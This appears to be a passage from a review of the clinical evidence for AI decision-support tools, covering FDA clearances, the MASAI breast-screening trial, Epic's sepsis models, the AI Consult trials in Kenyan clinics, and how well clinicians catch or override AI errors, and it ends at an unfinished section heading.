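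Every hospital in LEARNBOT received the training, so there was no control group, and Jones and colleagues acknowledge that the training's added value is unknown. The program shows that hospitals new to the operation can start with a death rate similar to that of established programs, and that surgeons improve at the exercises they practice. It is still unclear whether those exercises, the proctor or the choice of experienced hospitals protected patients. Jones and colleagues suggest a trial in which hospitals begin training at randomly assigned dates. But such a trial would isolate the effect of training only if the hospitals still waiting started robotic operations without it, and few surgeons or ethics committees are likely to agree to that.

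## Error rates and patient outcomes of AI decision support in medicine

Decision-support software affects patients only through what clinicians do with its output. Researchers can measure a program's error rate by comparing its findings with later diagnoses, but a more accurate program does not necessarily make patients healthier. Clinicians may ignore a correct warning or have already spotted the problem, and many patients recover regardless of what clinicians do. Measuring how the software and clinicians together affect patients requires a study that follows patients, and few AI devices have had one.

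### What FDA clearance requires

Lunde and coauthors looked for registered trials of each of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by December 5, 2025. They could link only 34 devices (2.5%) to a registered trial. In 28 of the 34 trials, the main outcome was diagnostic accuracy or another indirect measure. Only three trials had a main outcome that matters directly to patients, such as death, serious illness or the ability to function. Radiology accounted for 1,059 of the devices but only three of the trials.

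The FDA's 510(k) route allows AI devices onto the market without a prospective test on patients. Lin, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 668 of the 691 AI devices cleared by July 2023 had used it. A manufacturer that takes this route has to show that its product is "substantially equivalent" to one already legally on sale, called the predicate. The predicate may itself have been cleared by comparison with an older device, so a chain of clearances can grow without anyone testing whether patients benefit. About a third of the AI devices cleared this way trace back to devices without AI. Of the FDA's summaries for the 691 devices, six described a randomized trial and three reported patient outcomes.

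These counts may be incomplete. Lunde and coauthors took trial numbers from the FDA's summary pages, not all of which were available in full. Manufacturers submit these summaries before clearance, so they usually omit trials that start later. The researchers also searched the medical literature for device and company names, but that search can miss papers that describe a product only in general terms and cannot find unpublished company studies. The 34 trials counted include four retrospective ones, which a stricter count would exclude.

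The gap also matters more for some devices than for others. The case for a trial with deaths as the outcome is much stronger for a program that changes who gets treated than for software that reduces noise in a scan, which may not need one. Lunde and coauthors had no comparison group of devices without AI, for which the evidence may be just as weak. Some tools never appear on a regulator's list. Kenya's medical device regulator, for example, decided that a language-model assistant used in Nairobi clinics was outside its remit, although that assistant has better trial evidence than most cleared devices.

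### Breast screening with one reader or two

Sweden regularly invites women aged 40 to 74 for mammography, and two radiologists normally read each examination. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women in 2021 and 2022 to either this standard reading or AI-supported reading. In the AI-supported group, a commercial program, Transpara, gave each examination a risk score. One radiologist read the low-risk examinations and two read the high-risk ones, in which the program had already marked suspicious areas. This reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Radiologists still decided which women to recall for further tests, and at least one looked at every examination, so MASAI did not test AI reading on its own.

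The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing, either before the next round or within two years. Readers missed some of these tumors, and others grew after the screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reported the final results. The table's numbers of cancers found at screening were calculated from the sensitivities and the numbers of interval cancers.

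| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | about 338 | about 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Invasive interval cancers | 75 | 89 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

MASAI was a non-inferiority trial with a margin of 20%. The ratio of the two interval-cancer rates was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI-supported reading narrowly met the criterion. The data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more, so they do not establish the 12% reduction that press accounts such as ecancer's attributed to AI. Confirming a difference this small would take about 590,000 women per group, by the sample-size formula given earlier. The AI group also had fewer large and aggressive interval cancers, but Gommers and colleagues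 did not test these differences statistically.

The evidence that AI-supported reading finds more cancers at screening is much stronger, but it is less clear how much patients benefit. Radiologists found about 76 more cancers in the AI group, while only 11 fewer appeared afterwards. Because random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of tumors, most of the additional cancers must, apart from chance, be ones that ordinary screening would have found more than two years later or never. Finding a dangerous tumor years earlier can save a life, but finding one that would never have caused symptoms is overdiagnosis and exposes a woman to unnecessary treatment. The additional cancers were mostly small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes, which is consistent with both earlier detection of dangerous tumors and overdiagnosis.

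The same uncertainty affects sensitivity, because every additional cancer found at screening raises it, even a harmless one. Results from the next screening round would help resolve this, since the number of cancers detected in the control group should partly catch up if the AI mainly brought diagnoses forward.

False positives did not increase. Specificity was 98.5% in both groups, so radiologists recalled roughly 800 women without cancer in each. The AI group had more true positives, and no type of error that the trial measured clearly became more common.

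These results apply where AI takes over part of a second reader's work. In the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram, adding AI would not save a second reading, and the gain in detection could be larger or smaller than in Sweden.

### Sepsis alerts

In sepsis, the body's response to an infection damages its own organs, and prompt antibiotics can save lives. Hospitals therefore use software that calculates a sepsis risk score for each patient from the medical record and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold. Doctors and nurses decide whether the patient has sepsis and what to do.

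Epic Systems, a large US supplier of medical record software, released a sepsis model in 2018, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Wong, Otles and colleagues, who had not developed the model, tested it on patients whose data had not gone into it and published the results in 2021 as *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*. The model's sensitivity was 33%, so it missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts for 18% of all hospitalized patients, and its positive predictive value was 12%, meaning that 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. One weakness was that its inputs included antibiotic orders, so a high score could partly reflect a doctor's existing suspicion.

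Epic released a second version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022, which hospitals can adjust using their own past data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using it, but more than 100 health care organizations still had the original. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems. The researchers set the threshold in each health system so that the model would flag 60% of sepsis cases, then compared the false alarms.

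*Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) tested the second version of the sepsis model, without local adjustment, on 31,951 hospital stays in the Tufts Medicine system near Boston.

| Test | Version | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | False alarms per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 validation | 1 | 33% | 12% | 7 |
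| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 1 | set at 60% | 7% to 14% | 6 to 13 |
| Wong and colleagues, four systems | 2 | set at 60% | 13% to 26% | 3 to 7 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counting patients | 2 | 62% | 14.5% | 6 |
| Tuttle and colleagues, counting predictions | 2 | – | 4% | 24 |

The second version is better because it produced fewer false alarms at 60% sensitivity in all four systems, but it still missed 40% of cases. The score needed to reach that sensitivity ranged from 14 at the University of Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could get a very different mix of misses and false alarms.

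The 60% also leaves out patients who met the criteria for sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model does not work reliably without one. These were 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as misses, the model flagged about 42% of cases there (0.60 × 0.70). A warning would have given little notice in these cases, but a hospital that expects the software to catch most sepsis should know that the 60% excludes them.

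The last two rows of the table cover the same patients and scores but count results differently. Epic's model calculates a new score every 15 minutes. When researchers count patients, one timely alert makes the case a success, even after several false alarms in the same stay. When they count predictions, an alert counts as correct only if sepsis follows within a fixed period, which was eight hours at Tufts. Counting predictions is closer to what a nurse experiences, but the results depend on the length of that period. In the four systems that Wong and colleagues studied, staff would have had to evaluate 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis within 12 hours.

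Hospitals can reduce the interruptions by muting further alerts for a patient once one has fired. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated an eight-hour mute, the model's area under the curve fell from 0.62 to 0.53, probably because early false alarms silenced later alerts that would have been correct. The area under the curve is the probability that a model scores a random case higher than a random non-case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

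The alerts may also have affected the accuracy figures. The usual research definition of sepsis requires orders for cultures and antibiotics. Staff in the four systems could see the alerts, so an alert could prompt orders that then helped it count as correct. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the new version was introduced, which suggests that the effect was small. At Tufts the model ran silently, so its scores could not influence anyone.

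Neither study measured whether the alerts helped patients. The best evidence comes from other alert systems, and most of it concerns how quickly patients were treated. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, describes two randomized studies. In one, 598 emergency patients with sepsis received either standard care or standard care plus a warning flag and an automatic message to a pharmacist. With the alert, the median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours rather than 3.0, and patients spent a median of 24.1 days alive and out of hospital in the first four weeks, rather than 22.5. The pharmacist may have contributed as much to these differences as the prediction did. In the other study, at a Thai hospital, the share of patients who got antibiotics within an hour rose from 60.1% to 68.4%, but the median time fell by only four minutes.

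Both results cover only patients who had sepsis, so they do not measure how many people without it received unnecessary antibiotics because of a false alarm. This is the error most likely to increase when a hospital installs such a system.

Claims that sepsis alerts save lives rest on weaker study designs. The Targeted Real-time Early Warning System monitored 590,736 patients at five hospitals. Among patients with sepsis whom it flagged before they received antibiotics, mortality was 3.3 percentage points lower when clinicians responded to the alert within three hours. *Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care Medicine* calls this "rare prospective evidence" that an alert can improve outcomes. But the comparison included no patients without an alert, and prompt responses were not randomly assigned. Staff may have responded faster on well-run wards or to patients with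 more typical symptoms, and these patients might have done better anyway.

*Role of Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care Medicine* describes a before-and-after study by Boussina and colleagues in which hospital deaths from sepsis fell by 1.9 percentage points after emergency departments introduced an alert for nurses. Compliance with the recommended package of sepsis treatment rose by 5 points, which makes a real benefit plausible, but other changes at the hospitals during the same period could also have contributed.

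### AI Consult in Kenyan clinics

Language models can comment on almost any medical problem, so they need to be tested on more than a single disease. The largest tests in routine care took place at Penda Health, a network of clinics in and around Nairobi. Most patients there see clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised internship. Penda's tool, AI Consult, sends the officer's notes to OpenAI's GPT-4o at several points in the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. Officers can choose whether to open a yellow comment but must acknowledge a red one, and they make all the decisions.

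One officer, Vyonne Njeri, told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose who she thought had a cold (*This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, Michigan Public, 2026). A yellow comment from the tool flagged his fast heart rate, and when she listened to his chest she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. This is an example of how the tool can prevent a missed diagnosis, but a single case can't establish how often that happens.

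Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues (2025), in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care*, studied 39,849 visits, comparing officers who had the AI tool with officers who did not. Penda had chosen at random which officers got it. A panel of 108 doctors rated the notes from 5,666 visits without knowing which group each visit belonged to. In the main study period, the AI group had 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%).

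The share of visits with a diagnostic error fell from about 35% to 29%, and the share with a treatment error from about 57% to 49%. These rates are very high, partly because the raters counted omissions such as missing advice to the patient. The raters also often disagreed about what was an error, and their agreement beyond chance was only 0.22 to 0.29, where 1 is perfect.

Disagreement of this kind adds noise without favoring either group. A more serious problem is that the raters saw only the notes, not the patients. By the end of the study, notes in the AI group were longer, with a median of about 600 characters against 490. A clinician who gave the right advice but didn't write it down would be rated worse, so some of the improvement may be in record-keeping. When Korom and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-4.1 rate the visits, the reduction in treatment errors was 22% instead of 13%. They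 suggest that clinicians may have learned to write what language models look for, because one had already checked the same notes during the visit.

Patients' own reports showed no clear benefit. Eight days after the visit, 3.8% of the AI group and 4.3% of the other group were not feeling better, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Penda reached only about 39% of patients. Whether patients sought help elsewhere is also a poor measure of the quality of care, since those who had received inappropriate medicines were less likely to do so (7.9% against 12.3%), perhaps because they had got the medicine they wanted. Visits took longer with the tool, with a median of 16.4 minutes against 13.0 without it. OpenAI funded the study, and several of its employees were coauthors.

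*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, June 2026) reports a more rigorous trial. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult, which again used GPT-4o, and followed their patients for 14 days. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient returned with unresolved symptoms, needed unplanned care at a higher level, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis. Two members of a panel of six Kenyan family doctors judged each case without knowing the patient's group, and a third decided if they could not agree.

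Treatment failed in 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After adjustment for clinic and clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. Michigan Public reported a 23% decrease in treatment failures, although the AI group had slightly more failures before adjustment.

The adjustment could reverse the direction of the result because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. The Zimmerman clinic had 1,088 patients in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while Pipeline had 90 and 585. If some clinics have sicker patients, comparing the raw totals is unfair, and the adjusted figure is the better estimate. That figure corresponds to about five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 fewer to one more.

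The researchers designed the trial to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%, which was optimistic for a tool that officers were free to ignore. Detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take about 16,000 patients per group, more than three times as many as took part. This estimate uses the earlier formula and multiplies the result by 1.5, the trial's own adjustment because patients of the same officer tend to have similar results. Bilal Mateen, a coauthor, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people. The paper gives a similar figure, more than 100,000, for rarer events such as hospitalization and death, which affected 14 patients in the AI group and 17 in the control group.

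The family doctors found better notes in the AI group. Among 2,000 visits, the odds of an appropriate diagnosis were 1.74 times as high with AI, and the odds of an appropriate treatment plan were 1.71 times as high. However, the software let officers copy the AI's suggestions into the record, so a better written plan does not necessarily mean that the patient received different care.

More direct measures of treatment differed little between the groups. Among patients with a high fever, the decision to give or withhold antibiotics was right for 42% of the AI group and 46% of the control group, a difference that could be due to chance. Diagnosis and treatment of high blood pressure and childhood malnutrition were also similar. Officers with AI classified fewer patients as at risk of diabetes (50% against 54%). Agweyu and colleagues suggest that the AI helped officers recognize patients who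 already had the disease, though the officers could instead have missed more patients at risk. In an unplanned analysis, spending on antibiotics was 15 cents lower per patient with AI, and the AI cost 4 cents per patient.

The panel reviewed 1,000 of AI Consult's red alerts and judged 4.2% of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of these cases and partly in another 57.3%. In the earlier study, officers had left many red alerts unresolved until Penda began coaching them and showing them how they compared with colleagues. The share of visits that ended with a red alert then fell to about 20%, while it stayed near 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. The randomized trial added no such incentives, so its result reflects ordinary use of the tool. Pushing staff to respond to alerts might increase the benefit, but it might also lead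 them to follow more of the bad advice.

No serious adverse event in the trial was traceable to the AI. With only 33 such events among more than 9,000 patients, the trial could not have detected a small increase in rare harms.

### From written cases to patients

GPT-4o was already behind OpenAI's best models when the Kenyan trial began. OpenAI reports that o3, a later model, scored twice as high as GPT-4o on HealthBench, its test of answers to health questions, and much newer models have appeared since. The trial is therefore a poor guide to how accurate today's models are. Patients may not benefit twice as much from a model that scores twice as high, because written cases leave out much of the work of care.

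Written test cases don't test how well an AI system collects the facts, because whoever writes the case has already decided which symptoms and results to include. Sumant Ranji of the University of California, San Francisco, stresses this in *Insights from CODEX Director Sumant Ranji, MD, SFHM*, which comments on research including a randomized study by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) of language models as medical assistants for the public. Clinicians must diagnose from unstructured and incomplete information. Ranji considers the decisive test for AI tools that patients use themselves to be real triage, where patients arrive with undiagnosed problems. For now, Ranji advises patients not to rely on public chatbots for diagnosis or triage.

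AI Consult has a similar problem. A trained officer questions the patient, but the tool reads only what the officer types. Korom and colleagues reviewed 12 safety reports from their study. In three, the tool could not have helped because the necessary detail never reached the record or the patient left before the visit was complete. In six others, the tool raised an alert that might have prevented or reduced the harm, but the officer either could not see it or did not act on it. Two of these six patients died. One was an infant with low oxygen. The tool recommended oxygen, but this was early in the rollout, when red alerts did not always appear on the screen. The other was a young adult with chest pain whose officer was in the group without access to the tool. A more accurate model would not have changed any of these nine cases unless the officer had recorded more or responded to the alert.

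In the remaining three reports, the model itself failed. It did not suggest a safer course for a child with a misdiagnosed peptic ulcer, a woman who received an unsuitable medicine in early pregnancy, or a patient whose positive test for a stomach infection the officer had overlooked. Newer models might well catch such errors.

The possible benefit also depends on how often care fails without AI. In the Kenyan trial, about 98% of control patients had no treatment failure, so even perfect advice that every officer followed could have prevented only about two failures per 100 patients. AI may help more where cases are harder and specialists are scarce. *A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O’Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomized comparison in such a setting between usual care and care assisted by AMIE, Google's experimental medical language model. Where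 treatment fails in 20% of patients, a trial would need about 900 patients per group to detect a reduction by a quarter, compared with about 10,800 in clinics like Penda's, before any allowance for clustering.

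## How often human reviewers catch the machine's errors

In nearly all the studies of AI decision support described above, a clinician made the final decision, partly as a safeguard against software mistakes. AHRQ, the US agency for health-care quality, points out that this safeguard relies on people reviewing AI output effectively and consistently, which they don't always do. Whether review makes decisions safer depends on how often the AI is wrong, how many of its errors the reviewer corrects, and how many of its correct outputs the reviewer overturns.

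### When review lowers the error rate

Suppose an AI system gets a share e of its cases wrong. A reviewer corrects a share d of those errors and wrongly overturns a share w of the correct outputs. The final error rate is

e(1 − d) + (1 − e)w

The first term is the errors the reviewer misses, and the second is the errors the reviewer adds. If the AI is wrong in 5% of cases (e = 5%) and the reviewer wrongly changes 2% of its correct decisions (w = 2%), a reviewer who corrects 60% of the AI's errors leaves 2.0% and adds 1.9%, for a final error rate of 3.9%. A reviewer who corrects only 30% leaves 3.5% and adds the same 1.9%, for a final rate of 5.4%, which is worse than no review. Review breaks even when ed = (1 − e)w, which in this example means correcting 38% of the AI's errors (d = 38%).

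If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, the same w adds almost 2 percentage points to the error rate. Review then roughly doubles the error rate even if the reviewer catches every one of the AI's mistakes. In general, review lowers the error rate only when e is greater than w/(w + d). For a reviewer with d = 60% and w = 2%, that threshold is 3.2%, and the same reviewer would make a program with a lower error rate worse.

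In practice, d and w may change as the AI improves. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a paper on the limits of human review, cites evidence that inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets, so d may fall as errors become rarer. It also cites an analysis by Bastani and Cachon in which the pay needed to keep supervisors vigilant rises with the AI's accuracy. But people may also overturn a good program less often, which would lower w. If w fell to 0.5%, review at e = 1% would help whenever d was above about 50%.

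The model weights all errors equally. If the AI's errors are all missed cancers, and each does ten times as much harm as a needless follow-up, the break-even point at e = 5% drops from 38% to 3.8%. Reviewers can often order another test instead of accepting or rejecting the output, so an unfounded suspicion may waste time and money without leading to a wrong diagnosis. The model also leaves out learning, though reviewers may get better at judging the AI if they find out how their cases turned out.

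It also compares review with letting the AI decide alone. Where the law requires a person to supervise, or nobody would trust the AI by itself, it is more useful to compare review with a person working without AI. A person and an AI together can do worse than the AI alone and still do much better than the person alone. In *Over-Relying on Reliance*, Sivaraman, Morrison and colleagues (2025) go further, arguing that measures of trust, reliance and accuracy on the AI's own task often fail to capture when an AI tool is useful to clinicians.

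### Wrong advice on medical images

Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated advice even when other available evidence shows it is wrong, makes reviewers less likely to catch the machine's errors. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a study of AI security auditors that also reviews research on people, distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result from this bias: errors of commission, in which people follow incorrect advice, and errors of omission, in which they miss a problem because the machine did not flag it.

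Dratsch and colleagues (2023) measured errors of commission among 27 radiologists who read 50 mammograms. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes the experiment. The radiologists rated each image on BI-RADS, a scale of how suspicious a mammogram looks, after seeing a rating they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers had simulated the AI, making its first ten suggestions correct to establish its credibility and 12 of the other 40 wrong.

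The last column of the table applies the model to these results, with e = 30% (12 of 40).

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 38% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 36% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 29% |

Only the very experienced radiologists did better than the simulated AI would have done alone, and only by about one percentage point. They gave the right rating in 45.5% of the cases where the AI's suggestion was wrong (d), but the wrong rating in 17.7% of the cases where it was right. At those rates, review improves accuracy only if the AI errs in more than 28% of cases.

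These figures probably understate how well radiologists do in practice. A wrong BI-RADS category may be only one step from the right one, and w includes some errors the radiologists would have made without any advice. They had also just seen ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them a reason to trust the next one.

Experience helped more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, a study of brain scans in which the AI sometimes marked a normal vessel as a possible aneurysm. Inexperienced readers called such scans unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without AI but in only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 either way. The three experience groups had only nine readers in total, so individual differences could account for much of the contrast.

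Training may also matter outside medicine. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared cadets at the US Military Academy with the general public on an identification task. The cadets' odds of following wrong AI advice were about 61% lower, after adjusting for factors such as age, trust in AI and performance in practice rounds.

There are fewer estimates from real patients. *Black Box Warning*, a paper about language models in infectious-disease medicine, cites a study of electrocardiograms that software had wrongly labeled as atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. Clinicians accepted the wrong label in a quarter of cases, and 10% led to unnecessary drugs. The clinicians therefore caught about 75% of these errors (d), well above the break-even point in the first example, but the study gives no figure for w.

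Some studies report much lower rates of automation bias because they use a different denominator. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) had 28 pathology experts estimate the percentage of tumor cells in 20 images, first unaided and then, after a two-week break, with an AI estimate. An answer counted as correct if it was on the right side of 25%, the minimum needed for a type of DNA test. In 38 of all 560 readings with AI, an expert who had been right switched to the AI's wrong answer. Rosbach and colleagues describe this as a 7% rate of automation bias, similar to the 6% to 11% in earlier medical studies.

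But the 560 readings include those in which the AI was right and could not have misled anyone. About half of its estimates were highly accurate. If all the others were on the wrong side of 25%, the experts switched to a wrong answer in about 14% of the readings where the AI could have misled them, and the share is higher if fewer were wrong.

Correct advice fixed 29 errors in the same experiment, so slightly more of the switches were harmful than helpful. The estimates still moved closer to the truth on average. Without time pressure, the mean error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. Nobody reread the images without AI, so some switches may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than the AI's influence.

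Half the readings had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the average error in those readings was 28 points with the countdown and 19 without. With so few readings, this difference is only suggestive.

### Physicians who received planted errors

Qazi and colleagues tested whether AI training protects physicians from a language model's mistakes. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes their trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For a randomly chosen half of the physicians, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations.

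These physicians had a mean diagnostic score of 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those given error-free advice. The adjusted difference was 14.0 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Their first-choice diagnosis was correct in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the error-free group.

Both averages include the three cases in which everyone's advice was sound. If the two groups did equally well on those, the physicians with planted errors chose the right diagnosis in about 62% of the affected cases (2 × 76.1 − 90.5). That suggests a d of around 60%, but that figure includes cases in which the physician never saw the error. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so d was probably lower among those who did.

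The control group received correct AI advice, so the trial does not compare AI with no AI. It shows that errors in the advice made diagnoses worse, but the physicians might have scored even lower without advice. An AI that is wrong in half of all cases is also unrealistic. Rarer errors might be less harmful overall or harder to notice.

Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information misleads people whatever its source. A physician might have made the same mistakes after reading a wrong note from a colleague, and "automation bias" would then be the wrong name for the problem. The trial can't rule this out because it had no group that received the same errors from a human source. The danger to the patient is the same either way, but the remedy depends on the cause. Teaching physicians to distrust AI in particular will do little if they are too ready to accept any confident advice.

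### Whether experience corrects misplaced trust

Reviewers could raise d over time by noticing when the AI's advice turns out badly. *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026) tested this in two online experiments with 223 physicians. Each physician saw 60 fictitious patients with an invented disease. An AI had labeled half of the patients highly sensitive to a new drug and half less sensitive, but the labels were meaningless. The physician decided whether to treat each patient and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

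| | Drug that works | Drug that does nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 105 | 118 |
| Recovered with the drug / without it | 70% / 20% | 70% / 70% |
| "Highly sensitive" patients treated | 89% | 78% |
| "Less sensitive" patients treated | 56% | 37% |
| Drug's rating for "highly sensitive" patients (0–100) | 69.5 | 67.6 |
| Drug's rating for "less sensitive" patients | 51.0 | 47.2 |
| Correct rating for both | 50 | 0 |

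The physicians followed the labels and believed them afterwards. In the second experiment, they also credited a useless drug with recoveries that would have happened anyway. This is a mistake about the drug as well as about the AI, and people also made it in earlier experiments that did not mention AI.

But each physician had only limited evidence against the labels. In the first experiment, the average physician treated about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. With groups that small, chance will often make the recovery rates differ by 14 percentage points, and occasionally by 28. A physician who started out believing the AI would have had little reason to stop. Vinas and colleagues concede that deferring to it may have been reasonable, since the physicians knew nothing else about the disease and hadn't been told whether the system was validated. Physicians in the first experiment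 rated the AI's reliability at 3.65 out of 5 on average, but their ratings were not significantly associated with how often they gave the treatment. Physicians in the second experiment weren't asked about reliability.

It therefore seems unwise to expect clinicians to discover a faulty algorithm from their own patients, because outcomes usually take longer to appear and are less clear than in these experiments. A hospital has a much better chance of detecting the fault if it pools the outcomes of thousands of patients.

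An obvious failure can make reviewers attentive again, but perhaps only briefly. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, observed 36 people supervising an AI agent that wrote computer code. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken, and sometimes wrong in a way that passed the available checks. Participants who missed the hidden defects were often highly confident, because they had run generic checks that could not have revealed them. Participants resolved the hidden defect in 12 of 24 cases when it came right after a visible failure, but in only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The samples are small, but the results fit the older finding that people monitor reliable automation less closely, which also applies to drivers supervising a car that steers itself.

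### Correct advice that people reject

Researchers have measured the share of AI errors that reviewers catch (d) much more often than the share of correct AI advice that they reject (w), although w matters more when the AI is accurate. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*, a study of the AI tool at 16 Penda Health clinics in Kenya, found that clinicians ignored many beneficial recommendations. They had lost confidence in the tool after it gave them unsuitable advice, so an AI's errors can do indirect harm by leading people to reject more of its good advice.

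In the randomized trial at Penda, however, officers at least partly followed most of the red alerts that were unsafe or inappropriate. Too much or too little trust in the AI does not by itself explain why people ignore good advice and follow bad advice. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of studies of AI decision tools, reports that clinicians often cannot reliably tell correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

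A trial with 50 US physicians suggests that doctors can leave much of a model's good advice unused. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave half of the physicians access to a language model while they worked through a set of written cases. The median score was 76% with the model and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it.

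The physicians may have failed to elicit the right answer rather than rejected it, because many had little practice in questioning a language model. This possibility led to a second trial with the same cases, which Everett, Bunning and colleagues published in 2026 as *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*. Their version of GPT-4 diagnosed each case itself, compared its reasoning with the physician's, and listed where they agreed and disagreed. The 70 physicians scored 75% without AI and 82% or 85% with it, depending on whether the physician or the AI went first. The AI alone averaged 87%, which was not significantly higher than the scores of the physicians who used it.

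Everett and colleagues credit their tool's design for the improvement over the earlier trial. That is plausible, but familiarity with generative AI may also have contributed, since only 8% of their physicians had never used it, compared with 32% in the earlier trial.

AI's influence on physicians can be hard to detect in everyday care. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in which a statistical classifier could not distinguish notes by physicians who had the chatbot's help from notes by those who did not. The paper treats this as compelling evidence that physicians did not simply adopt the AI's assessments. But the notes would also look alike if physicians had ignored the chatbot's advice when it was right.

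### People and AI together across many experiments

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. They measured differences in performance in standard deviations (Hedges' g) to compare tasks with different scoring. On average, people with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39) than either people or AI alone, whichever did better.

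The result depended on which of the two was better. Where people were more accurate than the AI, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations. Where the AI was more accurate, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. Two tasks from one of the pooled experiments show the difference, with an AI that was right 73% of the time in both:

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
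| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

In the bird task, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's errors, because the error rate fell from 27% to 10%. In the hotel review task, they must have overturned at least 5.5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they also corrected any errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, reviewers will become less useful as AI overtakes them, even if they are just as careful as before.

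Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which were in the first one. People working with AI performed 0.53 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52) worse than whichever of the two did better alone. Without outlying experiments, the loss shrank to 0.20 but remained statistically significant. Only 54 of the experiments measured the AI alone, so the estimate of the loss is based on fewer experiments than the estimate of the gain. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the data, and the researchers checked only small samples of this work.

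These averages cover tasks from writing to image classification, and results varied widely between experiments, so they can't predict how a particular hospital's reviewers will do. There is still little pooled evidence for medicine. *Human–large language model collaboration in clinical medicine* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found only ten eligible studies, two of which had comparable diagnostic or treatment scores. In those two, clinicians scored 4.9 points higher with AI, but a new study's result would be expected to fall anywhere from 32 points lower to 41 points higher.

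### Remedies that change what reviewers see

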